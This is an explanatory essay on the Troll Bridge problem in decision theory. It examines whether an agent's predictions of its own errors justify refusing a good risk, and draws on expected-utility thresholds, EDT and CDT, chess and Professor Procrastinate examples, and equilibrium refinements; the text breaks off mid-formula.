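# Can an agent talk itself out of a good risk by predicting its own mistakes? Probabilistic agents and the Troll Bridge problem

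## The bridge, the troll and the charge of circular reasoning

Troll Bridge is a problem in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its acts will lead to. An agent wants to cross a river. It can walk across a bridge or wade through the water, a worse but safe route. Under the bridge lives a troll who knows how the agent thinks. If the agent crosses the bridge for a bad reason, the troll blows it up with the agent on it; otherwise, the troll leaves it alone. A safe bridge crossing is worth +10 to the agent, wading is worth 0, and an explosion is worth −10.

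Sam Eisenstat produced the results about the problem, and Abram Demski set them out in *Troll Bridge* (2019), a post on the online forum LessWrong. An earlier write-up was hard to follow because it gave the mathematics without the story. Demski describes agents of several designs that refuse to cross. An agent may have good reason to doubt itself and refuse, but Demski is troubled by how these agents arrive at the refusal. Each becomes certain that the bridge would blow up if it crossed, because it takes crossing as a sign that its own reasoning has failed. One of the agents weighs gains against losses in the ordinary way and still refuses to cross, however small the loss from an explosion.

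Demski defines a bad reason relative to the theory of choice being examined. People who favour that theory should themselves agree that the reason looks bad. For an agent that acts only on what it can prove, he has the troll blow up the bridge if the agent's logic is inconsistent, meaning that it proves a contradiction. For an agent that works with probabilities, the bad reason is a built-in instruction to cross if the agent is ever certain that it won't. Demski grants that people can dispute whether even his own examples meet this standard. Some defenders of the proof-seeking agent tell him that it reasons perfectly well and that the problem is unfair to it.

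In a later post, *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski describes the strong intuition behind the puzzle that the agent "could just cross, and all would be well". He contrasts the puzzle with a variant in which the troll also punishes anyone who crosses without a record of earlier safe crossings. Nobody can start such a record, because the first crossing always ends in an explosion. An agent that avoids that bridge makes no mistake, since nobody can use it. In the original problem, an agent with sound logic could cross for a good reason and collect its +10, but it talks itself out of crossing.

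### Credence, expected utility and two rules of choice

A credence is an agent's degree of belief in a statement, a number from 0 (certain that it is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). Credences obey the axioms of probability, so an agent's credence in a statement and its credence in the negation add up to 1. A conditional probability is the credence an agent has in one statement on the supposition that another is true:

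P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

Suppose I have credence 0.10 that my neighbour will see a doctor this week, and credence 0.02 that she will see a doctor and is seriously ill. My credence that she is seriously ill, given that she sees a doctor, is then 0.02 / 0.10, or 0.2. That may be much higher than my unconditional credence that she is seriously ill, because a visit would be evidence of illness even though it would not cause it. The formula is undefined when P(B), the probability of the condition, is 0. This matters for Troll Bridge because an agent that is certain it will not cross has no conditional probabilities for what would happen if it did.

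The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by the agent's credence that each will follow. An agent with credence 0.1 that the bridge will blow up if it crosses expects 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 8 from crossing and 0 from wading, so it should cross. Crossing would be a calculated risk, an act that may turn out badly but is chosen because its expected utility is higher than that of the safe option.

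Decision theorists have long disagreed about which credences should go into the average. Evidential decision theory (EDT) rates an act by the utility the agent expects conditional on performing it. Causal decision theory (CDT) rates an act by what it would bring about, and ignores what the act merely indicates. A crude use of EDT implies that my neighbour should stay at home rather than see a doctor, since people who see doctors are more often ill. CDT does not imply this. Just as seeing a doctor can indicate illness without causing it, crossing the bridge may be evidence that the agent's logic was already inconsistent, though it cannot make the logic inconsistent.

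An agent that draws this conclusion is making a self-prediction, which is a credence about its own acts or about how good they will be. People make such predictions constantly, and often rightly. For example, a tired driver who expects to misjudge an overtaking manoeuvre should stay in lane. The dispute over Troll Bridge is about whether the agent has a reason for its self-prediction comparable to the driver's tiredness.

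### The queen sacrifice

The disagreement began in the comments under *Troll Bridge*, where a reader thought the agent's reasoning was reasonable. The reader argued that if the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and to prove that, it must have proved that its logic is consistent. But by a theorem of Kurt Gödel's, a logic of this kind that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. The reader concluded that the bridge would then blow up, so the agent had better not cross.

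Demski accepted this as a fair paraphrase and said the reasoning was neither obviously pathological nor obviously sane. He replied that a chess player considering a move has to work out its consequences without assuming that she must have gone mad to play it. Only then can she call the move mad. If she presumes madness from the start, she may avoid a move only because it looks insane, when it looks insane only because she avoids it. He added that this principle would not by itself get the agent to cross the bridge. It would only rule out, as illegitimate, the agent's confidence that crossing would lead to an explosion.

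Chess suited the argument because a player who reasons badly can be punished by her own later moves, without an artificial device like the troll. The reader had asked for a case in which such thinking would lead a player to a mistake, and Demski gave this one. A player can move her queen into danger in a way that forces checkmate in four moves. She also believes, as a rule of thumb, that only poor players move their queens into danger, and that poor players would not manage a four-move checkmate. She concludes that if she makes the move, she should expect to blunder before completing the mate. So she leaves the queen where it is and gives up a forced win.

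The reader was not persuaded that she had done anything wrong, because a weak player with some evidence for the mate but no proof might do well to trust the rule that queen sacrifices usually fail. Demski agreed that the rule can outweigh mere evidence, but he objected to using it twice. The rule may count against the move when the player first looks at it. It should not count again, inside the imagined line of play, as a sign that the person who made the move is a bad player who will go on to play worse. He thought this second use defeats the purpose of imagining the move, which is to find out whether the move is good.

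The reader's next reply was better. Suppose a player's skill varies from day to day. If her last few moves were dumb, she should not rely on her skill today. She can foresee this before she has made any dumb moves, so until she knows that today is a good day, she should be wary of moves that especially attract bad players and turn out especially badly for them. The reader supported this with a worked example of a player whose moves are chosen by a vote among several subroutines of unequal quality. For such a player, a dumb-looking move is evidence about later moves, because the subroutines that produced it will probably help choose the next one.

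### What Demski conceded

Demski conceded this point. He wrote that if the Troll Bridge reasoning contains a mistake, predicting future dumb moves, conditional on a dumb-looking move now, is not an example of it. That inference, he said, "makes perfect sense". He added that if the inference is as similar to the Troll Bridge reasoning as he had been suggesting, then the Troll Bridge reasoning makes sense too.

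He held on to a narrower claim, that predicting dumb moves later does not make sense if that prediction is the player's only reason for thinking the present move is dumb. The prediction is sound if she already judges this to be a move she makes on her bad days. Without that prior judgement, she thinks the move is dumb because it will probably end badly, that it will end badly because her later moves will be bad, and that her later moves will be bad because this one is dumb.

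The second player has no outside reason, meaning a reason to think the move is bad that does not depend on the conclusion that it is bad. A record of lost games after similar moves would be an outside reason, and so would a bad night's sleep. Without one, her judgement is a circular self-prediction. It uses no evidence about her abilities, though it may look like modesty about them. She could make the same argument against any move on the board, including the one she would otherwise have thought best.

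By this standard, Demski's own queen example is not a clear case of circular reasoning. The player held her rule of thumb about queens before she looked at the position, so it is the kind of outside reason he came to accept. If she still goes wrong, I think it is because she applies the rule too broadly. Most poor players who lose their queens have not seen a forced mate. She believes she has, so their record is weak evidence about her move, though how weak depends on how often she sees mates that are not there. Demski offered no better example. He admitted that he had no natural set-up that would lead a player to reason in a circle, and said his point was that this would be a crazy way to reason. Accepting outside reasons therefore mostly clears the chess player of the charge, and the argument returns to the bridge problem.

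### An agent that can take a risk

Demski was undecided about the charge of circularity against the agent that acts only on proof, but thought it much stronger against the other agent in the bridge problem. The troll's threat to punish dumb crossings gives no independent reason to think that crossing is dumb, because it doesn't determine who counts as a dumb crosser. But the proof-based agent's own design might supply a reason. The agent never acts without proof, and it cannot know that crossing is safe because it cannot prove its own logic consistent. So if it ever did cross, something would have gone wrong with it. Demski could imagine deciding that this agent is like the player who knows about her bad days.

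The probabilistic agent has no such excuse, because it doesn't need a proof of safety before it acts. It can cross as a calculated risk, which doesn't imply that its reasoning is faulty. Demski concluded that its reasoning for not crossing "seems absolutely circular". The agent has no prior reason to think crossing is dumb, and even if it thought crossing was more likely dumb than not, he saw nothing that would entitle it to complete certainty. He inferred that the risk of crossing should be worthwhile under some utilities that still rank a safe crossing above wading and wading above an explosion. This inference can be checked with numbers.

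Another commenter, Andrew Jacob Sauer, had made the same point more simply. An agent that is confident but not certain of its own consistency would cross because the expected utility of crossing is above zero. That is a good reason to cross and doesn't show that the agent is inconsistent. Sauer added that surviving the trip would give the agent some independent confirmation that its logic is sound.

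Demski agreed that this should happen but doubted that it would. An agent that is unsure about logic must still accept a proof when it finds one. If the proof that crossing ends in disaster also works for this agent, the agent is no longer uncertain, and crossing is no longer a calculated risk. Demski later added the probabilistic version to his post to show that the proof does work. He therefore holds that the agent's certainty is unreasonable, but that an agent built to this design cannot avoid it.

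Two questions remain about what the agent should do. The first is whether its self-prediction is coherent, or whether the agent expects disaster only because it expects disaster. The second, which is easier to make exact, is which utilities would justify crossing if the agent kept some doubt about whether the bridge would blow up.

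## Which utilities make a risky crossing worthwhile

Let G be what the agent gains by crossing safely instead of wading, and L what it loses by being blown up instead of wading. Both are positive numbers. Let p be the agent's credence that the bridge will blow up if it crosses. Wading is worth 0, so crossing has the higher expected utility when

(1 − p)G − pL > 0

Rearranging gives G > p(G + L), and therefore

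p < G / (G + L)

The fraction on the right is the highest risk of an explosion the agent should tolerate. If p equals this threshold, crossing and wading are equally good, and the probabilistic agent in *Troll Bridge* breaks ties by not crossing. The table keeps G at 10 and varies the loss. Its last column gives the expected utility of crossing for an agent with credence 0.1 in an explosion.

| Loss L | Threshold for p | Expected utility of crossing at p = 0.1 |
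|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 8 |
| 1000 | about 0.0099 | −91 |
| 0.000001 | about 0.9999999 | about 9 |

An agent that stands to lose 1000 should refuse a risk of one in ten, and even one in a hundred is slightly too high. The tiny loss in the last row is Demski's example. He holds that an agent facing it should cross unless its credence that its logic is consistent is "similarly small". By the formula, wading is the better choice only if that credence is below about one in ten million.

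The same calculation works for everyday risks. *Decision Theory*, Thoma's survey of the field, gives the example of choosing whether to spend a year living on a boat that may not be seaworthy. The year is worth 200 if the boat is sound and 20 if it is not, while staying at home is worth 100. G is therefore 100 and L is 80, so the threshold is 100/180, or about 0.56. Thoma puts the chance that the boat is unseaworthy at 0.5, which is below the threshold, so going to sea has a higher expected utility than staying at home, 110 compared with 100.

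### What the utilities measure

Dividing the top and bottom of the threshold by G turns it into 1 / (1 + L/G), so the threshold depends only on the ratio of the loss to the gain. An agent with G = 10 and L = 10 should take the same risks as one with G = 3000 and L = 3000.

This makes sense because utilities have no natural zero or unit. Multiplying all of an agent's utilities by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, doesn't change what the agent prefers, just as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change how hot it is. Thoma notes that these changes preserve the ratios between differences in utility, and L/G is one of those ratios.

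Eisenstat's original version of the problem poses the same risk as Demski's, although its payoffs look different. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* has no bridge or troll. Its agent chooses between an action worth 5 for certain and one worth 10 if Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard formal theory of the natural numbers, is consistent and 0 if it is not. Doubling these payoffs and subtracting 10 gives Demski's 0, +10 and −10, so the threshold is 0.5 in both versions.

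Every agent in this discussion ranks a safe crossing above wading and wading above an explosion, but that ranking is compatible with any threshold between 0 and 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes how Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proposed to get more information from an agent by offering it lotteries. At the bridge, the method is to offer the agent a lottery that ends in either a safe crossing or an explosion, and to adjust the odds until it is indifferent between the lottery and wading. If it is indifferent when the chance of an explosion is 0.5, wading lies halfway between the other two outcomes on its utility scale. If it is indifferent when that chance is about 0.0099, wading lies about 99 per cent of the way from an explosion to a safe crossing.

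The threshold is the chance of an explosion at which the agent is indifferent. An agent's utilities therefore determine how much risk it would accept from a roll of dice, which doesn't depend on its own reasoning. Suppose an agent would accept a 40 per cent risk of an explosion from dice, but refuses to cross the bridge for the same prizes. If it maximizes expected utility, it must think the risk on the bridge is higher than 40 per cent. It refuses because of its beliefs about the bridge, not because it is especially afraid of explosions.

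### When no utilities can help

Demski inferred that some utilities with the same ranking should make crossing worthwhile. Whether he is right depends on a single fact about p:

*For every p below 1, some utilities that rank a safe crossing above wading and wading above an explosion make crossing the best choice. For p = 1, none do.*

If p is 0, the expected utility of crossing is G, which is positive whatever the loss. If p is between 0 and 1, crossing is worthwhile for any positive G if L is positive and smaller than G(1 − p)/p. Such an L exists because G(1 − p)/p is greater than 0, and it makes pL smaller than (1 − p)G, which is the condition for crossing. If p is 1, the expected utility of crossing is −L, which is negative for every positive L, whatever G is.

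An agent with credence 0.999 that the bridge will blow up should still cross if a safe crossing is worth 10 and the loss is 0.01, though only just. If the loss is 10, it should cross when a safe crossing is worth more than 9990. Only the ratio of the two matters, so raising the value of a safe crossing works as well as reducing the loss. If the agent's credence is 1, neither change makes crossing worthwhile, because the agent gives no weight to a safe crossing.

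One commenter on *Troll Bridge* blamed the agent's refusal on excessive caution. The commenter argued that an agent using logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or refuted, would give the consistency of PA a probability strictly between 0 and 1, and would cross if it liked crossing enough and did not much mind being blown up. That is correct if p is the agent's credence that PA is inconsistent. Demski replied that the agent is not following a policy of avoiding the worst case. He says of his probabilistic agent: "It isn't weighing the risk; it's decided that the worst outcome is inevitable." In the formula, he claims that its p is 1.

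An agent that refuses to cross however small the loss is not necessarily certain of an explosion. If it refuses at L = 0.000001, its p must be at least 0.9999999 at that loss. Refusal at every loss would imply that p is 1 if p stayed the same while the utilities changed. But the troll responds to the agent's reasons, which depend partly on its utilities, so p might depend on them too. Suppose that p always lay halfway between the threshold and 1. With G = 10, p would be 0.75 when L is 10 and would approach 1 as L shrank. This agent would never cross, although it would never be certain of an explosion. Demski's claim therefore needs an argument about what the agent can prove.

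### If the explosion is infinitely bad

Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that an agent whose preferences among lotteries satisfy certain axioms behaves as if it maximized expected utility. One of the axioms, continuity, implies that for any three outcomes the agent ranks as best, middling and worst, there is some probability p strictly between 0 and 1 that makes two options equally good to the agent. One is the middling outcome for certain, and the other is a lottery that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise.

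The threshold for crossing the bridge is therefore always strictly between 0 and 1. However much the agent dreads the explosion or wants to cross, some risk is small enough to be worth taking and some is too great. The lemma above concerns which utilities justify a given risk, whereas continuity guarantees that, for any given preferences, there is a risk they justify.

Even people who reject the axiom usually seem to act in line with it. They think no chance of a slightly better day could justify any chance of death, yet they might drive across town to a better bakery and accept a tiny risk of a fatal crash. An agent could still have preferences that violate the axiom, so it matters what such an agent would do at the bridge.

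Setting the utility of an explosion to minus infinity works badly, because every crossing with any risk then has an expected utility of minus infinity. The agent therefore cannot prefer a bridge that is almost certainly safe to one that is almost certainly mined. In *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries*, Russell (2020) proves a theorem that points to a better method. He drops continuity but keeps a form of independence, the axiom that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery does not change which of them the agent prefers. Sequences of numbers can then replace single utilities. The agent compares two sequences by their first entries and looks at later entries only to break ties, much as a dictionary orders words.

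Two entries are enough for the bridge. Let an explosion be worth (−1, 0), wading (0, 0) and a safe crossing (0, 10). The expected value of crossing is then (−p, 10(1 − p)). If p is above 0, the first entry is negative and the agent wades, whatever the second entry is. It crosses only if p is exactly 0, so its threshold has fallen to 0. If it had to cross one of two bridges, though, it would still choose a risk of 0.001 over a risk of 0.9.

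An agent like this refuses because of what it values. It would turn down the same gamble on dice, so its refusal isn't evidence that it reasons strangely about itself. Such an agent would also be impractical. Wading presumably carries some slight risk of a comparable disaster, and if so, the agent would always choose whatever made disaster least likely and use its other preferences only to break ties.

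In the opposite case, a safe crossing is infinitely good, worth (1, 0), and an explosion is only finitely bad, worth (0, −10). Crossing is then worth (1 − p, −10p), which is better than wading for every p below 1. At p = 1, the agent is certain it won't get the infinite reward, so crossing is worth (0, −10) and the agent wades.

### Learning from a first crossing

If the agent will face the same bridge many times rather than once, a first crossing may be worth the risk for what the agent learns from it. Suppose the bridge is either always safe for this agent or never safe, as it would be if safety depended only on whether the agent's logic is consistent. One successful crossing then shows that every later crossing will be safe. If the bridge blows up, the agent stays on its own side in every later round and loses nothing more.

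Over n rounds, the plan to try the bridge once and act on the result has an expected utility of (1 − p)nG − pL. It beats never crossing when

p < nG / (nG + L)

With G = 10 and L = 1000, the threshold for a single round was about 0.0099. For 100 rounds it is 1000/2000, or 0.5. At p = 0.1, the first crossing alone has an expected utility of −91, so an agent that judged each round separately would refuse to cross. But there is a 0.9 chance that the first crossing allows 99 more safe crossings, worth 990 in total. This adds 891, so the whole plan has an expected utility of +800.

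The benefit depends on the danger being the same from round to round. If each crossing carried an independent risk, a success would teach the agent nothing, and the threshold would stay at 0.0099 however many rounds there were. Even if the danger is constant, with these payoffs an agent whose p is 0.999 would need more than 99,900 rounds to justify a first attempt. If its p is 1, no number of rounds is enough, because it is certain that the crossing will fail.

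The reader who argued with Demski about chess raised a different objection to experimenting. He granted that in a simple repeated version the first crossing shows whether the agent is dumb, but pointed out that an agent maximizing its worst-case outcome should still never cross. He is right, since never crossing guarantees 0 and a first attempt might lose L. But the same rule excludes any gamble with a possible loss, whatever the odds, so it doesn't suit an agent that is supposed to weigh them.

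A designer also can't rely on having the agent cross at random now and then to learn whether crossing is safe. In Demski's version of the problem for such agents, a random crossing counts as a bad reason, so the troll blows up the bridge. The explosion is evidence about random crossings, not considered ones. A simple learning program that does no logical reasoning may fail to distinguish the two, and may never learn to cross. But if it starts with a high enough expectation of success, it crosses from the outset and keeps crossing. Demski does not count this as a true case of Troll Bridge, because the outcome depends on the program's initial credence.

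### Which probability belongs in the formula

The formula is reliable only if p is the right probability, and "the chance that the bridge blows up if the agent crosses" is ambiguous. It could mean the agent's prior credence that it would have a bad reason, its credence in an explosion conditional on crossing, or its credence that an explosion would follow if it were to cross.

Sometimes the prior credence is the wrong one to use. Suppose the boat in Thoma's example has a 0.6 chance of being unseaworthy, but only 0.2 if its owner decides to live on it, because she would then have the hull repaired. A year at sea is worth 92 using the prior chance, so she should stay at home, but 164 using the chance given her decision, so she should go. According to Thoma, Richard Jeffrey replaced prior probabilities with probabilities given the act for this kind of reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's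 *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* notes that EDT and CDT interpret such probabilities differently. The two theories agree about the boat because the decision to live on it causes the repair.

Evidential and counterfactual reasoning can recommend different actions at the bridge. Suppose an agent has credence 0.01 that its logic is faulty, in which case it would certainly cross and be blown up, and credence 0.0025 that its logic is sound and it will cross safely. Its credence that it will cross is then 0.0125, and its credence in an explosion conditional on crossing is 0.01/0.0125, or 0.8. With Demski's payoffs, crossing has an expected utility of −6, so under EDT the agent should wade. If the agent instead asks what would happen if it were to cross, it can keep its credence in faulty logic at 0.01, because crossing would not make sound logic faulty. Crossing then has an expected utility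 of 9.8, so the agent should cross.

The losses the agent should risk also depend on which probability it uses as p. When G is 10, a p of 0.01 justifies crossing for any loss below 990, and a p of 0.8 only for a loss below 2.5. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* allows that beliefs about what would happen might be spread over the good and the bad outcome, but treats certainty of the bad one as surprising. Any such spread leaves p below 1, so the agent would cross for some utilities. Demski's probabilistic agent uses its conditional credence as p, which is 1 for an agent of its design, however small its prior credence that its logic is faulty.

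## Planning around one's own foreseeable mistakes

Demski accepted that a chess player can have good reason to expect to make bad moves later in a game. Whether this should change her present move depends on the probabilities involved, which she can combine using Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a credence in light of evidence.

Suppose a chess player is careless on 10 per cent of days and cannot tell at the board which kind of day it is. She is considering a queen sacrifice. She wins after 95 per cent of such sacrifices on careful days, but after only 20 per cent on careless days. A safe move would win half the time on any day. If playing the sacrifice were no evidence of which kind of day it was, her chance of winning with it would be 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.875, and she should play it.

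But she also keeps a record. When she checks her old games with a chess program, she can see which days were careless. On those days she sacrificed her queen in 50 per cent of the positions that offered the chance, and on careful days in 5 per cent. Her credence that today is careless, given that she sacrifices, is therefore

P(careless | sacrifice) = (0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.05 / 0.095 ≈ 0.526

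Her chance of winning after the sacrifice is then 0.526 × 0.2 + 0.474 × 0.95, or about 0.555. That is much worse than 0.875 but better than the safe move, so she should sacrifice.

Now suppose her record shows sacrifices in only 2 per cent of positions on careful days. Her credence that today is careless rises to 0.05 / 0.068, about 0.735, and her chance of winning falls to about 0.40, so she should play the safe move. She is as skilled as before on each kind of day, but she now sacrifices so rarely when careful that doing so is a strong sign of carelessness. The two moves are equally good when she sacrifices in about 3.7 per cent of positions on careful days.

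The record is her outside reason. She compiled it from finished games before this position arose, so it doesn't depend on whether she judges this sacrifice good. The calculation would be different if the rates depended on the verdict she is trying to reach. She can also use the record before she touches a piece. If in the past she sacrificed whenever a sacrifice looked best to her, then the fact that one looks best now is already evidence about what kind of day she is having. In practice, the evidence may be too thin to settle the matter. The difference between five sacrifices and two in a hundred careful positions could easily be luck, so a real player often wouldn't know whether her true rate was above or below 3.7 per cent.

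### Professor Procrastinate

Moral philosophers have long disputed whether people's expected failures affect what they ought to do now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) traces the standard example to Holly Smith, who published it in 1978. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter discussed a version in 1986. In the example, a graduate student asks Professor Procrastinate to review a paper before a job talk. If she agrees and writes the review, the student will get a first-rate job. If she declines, the student will get mediocre comments from someone else and a second-rate job. If she agrees and writes nothing, the student will get no job at all. She can write the review, but if she agreed, she would freely choose not to.

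Actualists hold that she ought to decline, because the outcome would actually be better if she declined than if she agreed. Possibilists hold that she ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best course of action open to her. Both sides can accept that she is able to write the review, but they disagree about whether "agree and write" should count as an option when she decides how to answer the student.

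Her problem has the same form as the bridge once we assign utilities to the outcomes. Let the first-rate job be worth 10, the second-rate job 6 and no job 0. Declining is the safe choice. Agreeing could gain her 4 or lose her 6, so she should tolerate a risk of failure of up to 4/(4 + 6), or 0.4. If she thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that she won't write the review, she should agree. Participants in the debate usually assume that there is a fact about what she would do, so the risk is either 0 or 1. *Probabilism* proposes a third view for cases where the future is open, and claims that this view resolves the conflicting intuitions.

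An obvious objection to possibilism is that it tells Procrastinate to agree even though she won't write. If she agrees, she brings about the worst outcome, however bad that is. Possibilists reply that her unconditional obligation is to agree and write. Given that she won't write, she may also have a conditional obligation to decline. They can also accept that a friend who knows her habits may advise her to decline. Fred Feldman compares the friend to someone dealing with a child who always does the opposite of what he is told. If many lives depend on the child turning right, nobody should tell him to turn right, even though he ought to do so.

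Christopher Woodard argues that possibilism looks less attractive when only the agent's own interests are at stake. In his example, a woman would benefit from taking a flight, but she is afraid of flying and would not board the plane if she bought a ticket. That seems clearly relevant to whether she should buy one. Possibilists can again reply with conditional obligations, but buying the ticket would still waste her money.

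### The objection that actualism excuses vice

Actualism seems to let people escape their obligations by having bad characters. Procrastinate avoids a duty to help the student only because she is disposed to neglect it. In a more extreme case, a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today, though he could kill nobody on either day. Actualists must still say that he ought to kill one person today, because the outcome would be better than if he did not.

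One reply is that ignoring these facts is worse, because the student will end up without a job whether or not Procrastinate's failure is her own fault. Jackson and Pargetter go further and say she has two obligations, which arise from different sets of options. She ought to agree and write when the options are everything she can do over the whole period, and she ought to decline when the options are only the answers she can give now. To hold both claims, they give up the principle that anyone who ought to do two things together ought to do each of them.

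Jackson and Pargetter argue, in a passage that *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes, that Procrastinate can do everything she ought to do. She ought to decline only because she would not write the review. If she did agree and write it, she would have no duty to decline. Critics answer that the theory doesn't tell her which obligation takes priority when she has to reply to the student.

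Possibilism also excuses bad character. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Apathetic Andy, who could donate to charity tomorrow whether he spends tonight playing video games or reading Peter Singer, but will donate only if he reads Singer. Possibilists must permit him to play the games because he could still donate afterwards, while actualists say he should read Singer.

In *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, White tries to accept what is right in the objection to self-prediction without ruling self-prediction out. He thinks someone who would like to phone his mother on Mother's Day, but will probably say something cruel if he does, may reasonably send an email instead. The philosopher Berislav Marušić objects that a person who predicts what he will say treats his words as if they were not up to him. White answers that the caller only doubts he will keep a resolution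 made before the call, and doesn't deny responsibility for what he would say. A separate argument holds that people cannot use predictions of the choice they are currently making. It doesn't apply here, because the caller is deciding whether to phone and predicting what he would say later.

White still thinks that simply maximizing expected value permits too much. Pierre expects to betray a friend's secret eventually, so he betrays it now, when doing so will make him popular. A dieter who expects to give up soon orders a pizza. Both may be right about the probabilities, but White says they are giving in to their failings rather than coping with them. Each man had already judged that the popularity or the pizza was not a good enough reason, and predicting his own failure doesn't make it a better one. The caller, by contrast, gives up the call to avoid the harm his temper would do.

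The chess player who avoids the sacrifice counts as coping under White's test. She takes no forbidden pleasure in the safe move, and she would gladly play the sacrifice if she trusted herself to finish the win. The charge of excusing vice also has little force against her, because her future failures are errors rather than choices she knows to be wrong. An agent at the bridge that doubts its own logic is more like her than like Pierre. If its self-prediction is unsound, the fault lies in its evidence rather than in a failure to take responsibility.

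A high chance of failure doesn't always justify the safe choice, either. White describes Green, who has committed a serious crime and is standing outside a police station. If he goes in, he will probably walk out again without confessing. He may still have good reason to go in, because a confession matters a great deal and a failed attempt would do him little harm. Similarly, an agent that will probably fail may still have good reason to cross the bridge if the loss is small enough.

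### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

Economists found a similar problem in people whose preferences change over time. Robert Strotz analysed it in the 1950s, and Peter Hammond treated it more generally in 1976. A naive chooser starts the plan that looks best now without asking whether she will want to finish it. A sophisticated chooser works backwards from her last choice, using her prediction of each choice to work out the one before it. She then considers only the plans she would carry out.

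If Procrastinate is naive, she agrees to review the paper because "agree and write" is worth 10, but she doesn't write the review and gets 0. If she is sophisticated, she foresees that she wouldn't write it, so she declines and gets 6. Strotz also considered precommitment, in which people make it hard for themselves to change course later. Procrastinate might give the student a cheque to cash if the review doesn't arrive. If the threat works and lowers her payoff by less than 4, she does better than by declining.

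Edward McClennen defended a third way of choosing in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and then carries it out because she adopted it, even if by then she would otherwise prefer to do something else. If Procrastinate is resolute, she agrees, writes and gets 10 without needing a cheque. McClennen's argument is practical: a sophisticated chooser treats her later self as an opponent to outmanoeuvre, so she misses opportunities and uses up resources on precommitment. The usual objection is that, when the time comes to write, Procrastinate needs a reason to carry out a plan she no longer wants to follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions this literature and describes intuitions about the prudential cases as at least mixed.

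An agent who makes a resolution still has to predict whether she will keep it. If Procrastinate intends to be resolute but thinks she has only an even chance of keeping her resolution, agreeing is worth 5 and declining is worth 6. Resolve also helps against changes of mind, but not every mistake is a change of mind. The careless chess player still wants to win when she blunders. Resolving to check every move twice might raise her chances above 20 per cent, but merely resolving to play the winning moves wouldn't help her find them.

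### Slips of the hand

Game theorists have a precise way to represent accidental mistakes. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies. Some of these equilibria depend on everyone being certain that nobody will make an unexpected move. In 1975, Reinhard Selten proposed testing them by giving every player a "trembling hand", meaning that each possible move has at least a tiny chance of being made by accident. An equilibrium is perfect if it is the limit of equilibria in such games as the chance of a slip shrinks to zero.

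In an extensive game, where players move in sequence, Selten's test applies at every point where a player chooses. A player who will move again must therefore allow for her own later slips as well as those of others. In Eric van Damme's quasi-perfect equilibrium, from 1984, each player by contrast allows for slips by the other players but assumes that she will make none herself from now on, even if she has already made one.

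*Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium* (Blume and Meier, 2019) gives a single-player example that seems to favour Selten. The player can take a prize worth 1 immediately, or move on to a second choice between 1 and 0. Under van Damme's definition, both first moves are acceptable, since she is sure she will choose correctly later. Blume and Meier find this odd because, if mistakes are possible at all, she gains nothing by giving herself the chance to make one.

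Jean-François Mertens devised a voting game that supports van Damme's approach. Two players must choose which of them will do an easy task. Both get 1 if the task goes well and 0 if it doesn't. They vote in secret. If both name the same player, that player does the task. If each votes for themselves, one of them is chosen at random and doesn't learn that the choice was random. If each votes for the other, an outsider who never fails does the task.

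Suppose player 1 would make a mistake in the task 2 per cent of the time and player 2 would make one 1 per cent of the time. The table gives player 1's expected payoff, first counting and then ignoring his own chance of a mistake.

| Player 2 votes for | Player 1 votes for | Counting his own slips | Ignoring his own slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herself | Himself | 0.985 | 0.995 |
| Herself | Player 2 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
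| Player 1 | Himself | 0.98 | 1 |
| Player 1 | Player 2 | 1 | 1 |

If player 1 takes his own possible slips into account, he should vote for player 2, however she votes. If he ignores them, voting for player 2 is weakly dominated, meaning that voting for himself is never worse and sometimes better. Under Selten's definition, both players use the same slip probabilities. At least one player is therefore at least as likely as the other to do the task incorrectly, and that player votes for the other. This is true however small the probabilities are, and so also in the limit, where nobody slips. In the only quasi-perfect equilibrium, by contrast, each player votes for himself or herself and does the task correctly if chosen.

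Mertens, quoted by Blume and Meier, concluded that van Damme's concept is "far superior to the original unqualified perfection itself". But player 1's vote is hard to defend only in the limit, when the probability of a slip has shrunk to zero and he still votes as if it had not. If he bungles such tasks 2 per cent of the time, the first column of payoffs is the right one and he should vote for his colleague.

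Blume and Meier propose a compromise in which each player allows for her own later slips but treats them as infinitely less likely than slips by the other players taken together. In the one-player game she takes the prize at once, because nobody else's slips are relevant. In Mertens's game each player votes for himself or herself, since every equilibrium of the new kind is also quasi-perfect. Blume and Meier report that the perfect and quasi-perfect equilibria are the same for almost all payoffs, so the choice of definition matters only when payoffs are tied in special ways.

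None of these definitions describes the chess player. Her chance of error is substantial and doesn't shrink to zero. More importantly, the slips in these models are independent, so a bad move now is no evidence of a bad move later. Her errors tend to occur together because they have a common cause, the kind of day she is having. A theory that represents her needs a hidden fact that influences both her present choice and what happens afterwards.

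### Choosing an act or a whole policy

*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives a theory for an agent that alternates between acting and observing until a fixed time. A hidden state may affect both its acts and its observations. The agent has a model of this process, including the probability of its own acts given each hidden state. The model must give every act a nonzero probability so that the agent can condition on it.

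A policy is a rule that specifies what to do after every possible sequence of acts and observations. Everitt and colleagues found that EDT can be extended to such problems in two ways. An action-evidential agent treats only the act it is about to perform as evidence about the hidden state. A policy-evidential agent also treats its whole future policy as evidence, including what it would do in situations that may never arise. If s is the hidden state, h the history so far, a the next act and π the future policy, the credences they use are

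action-evidential: P(s | h, a)

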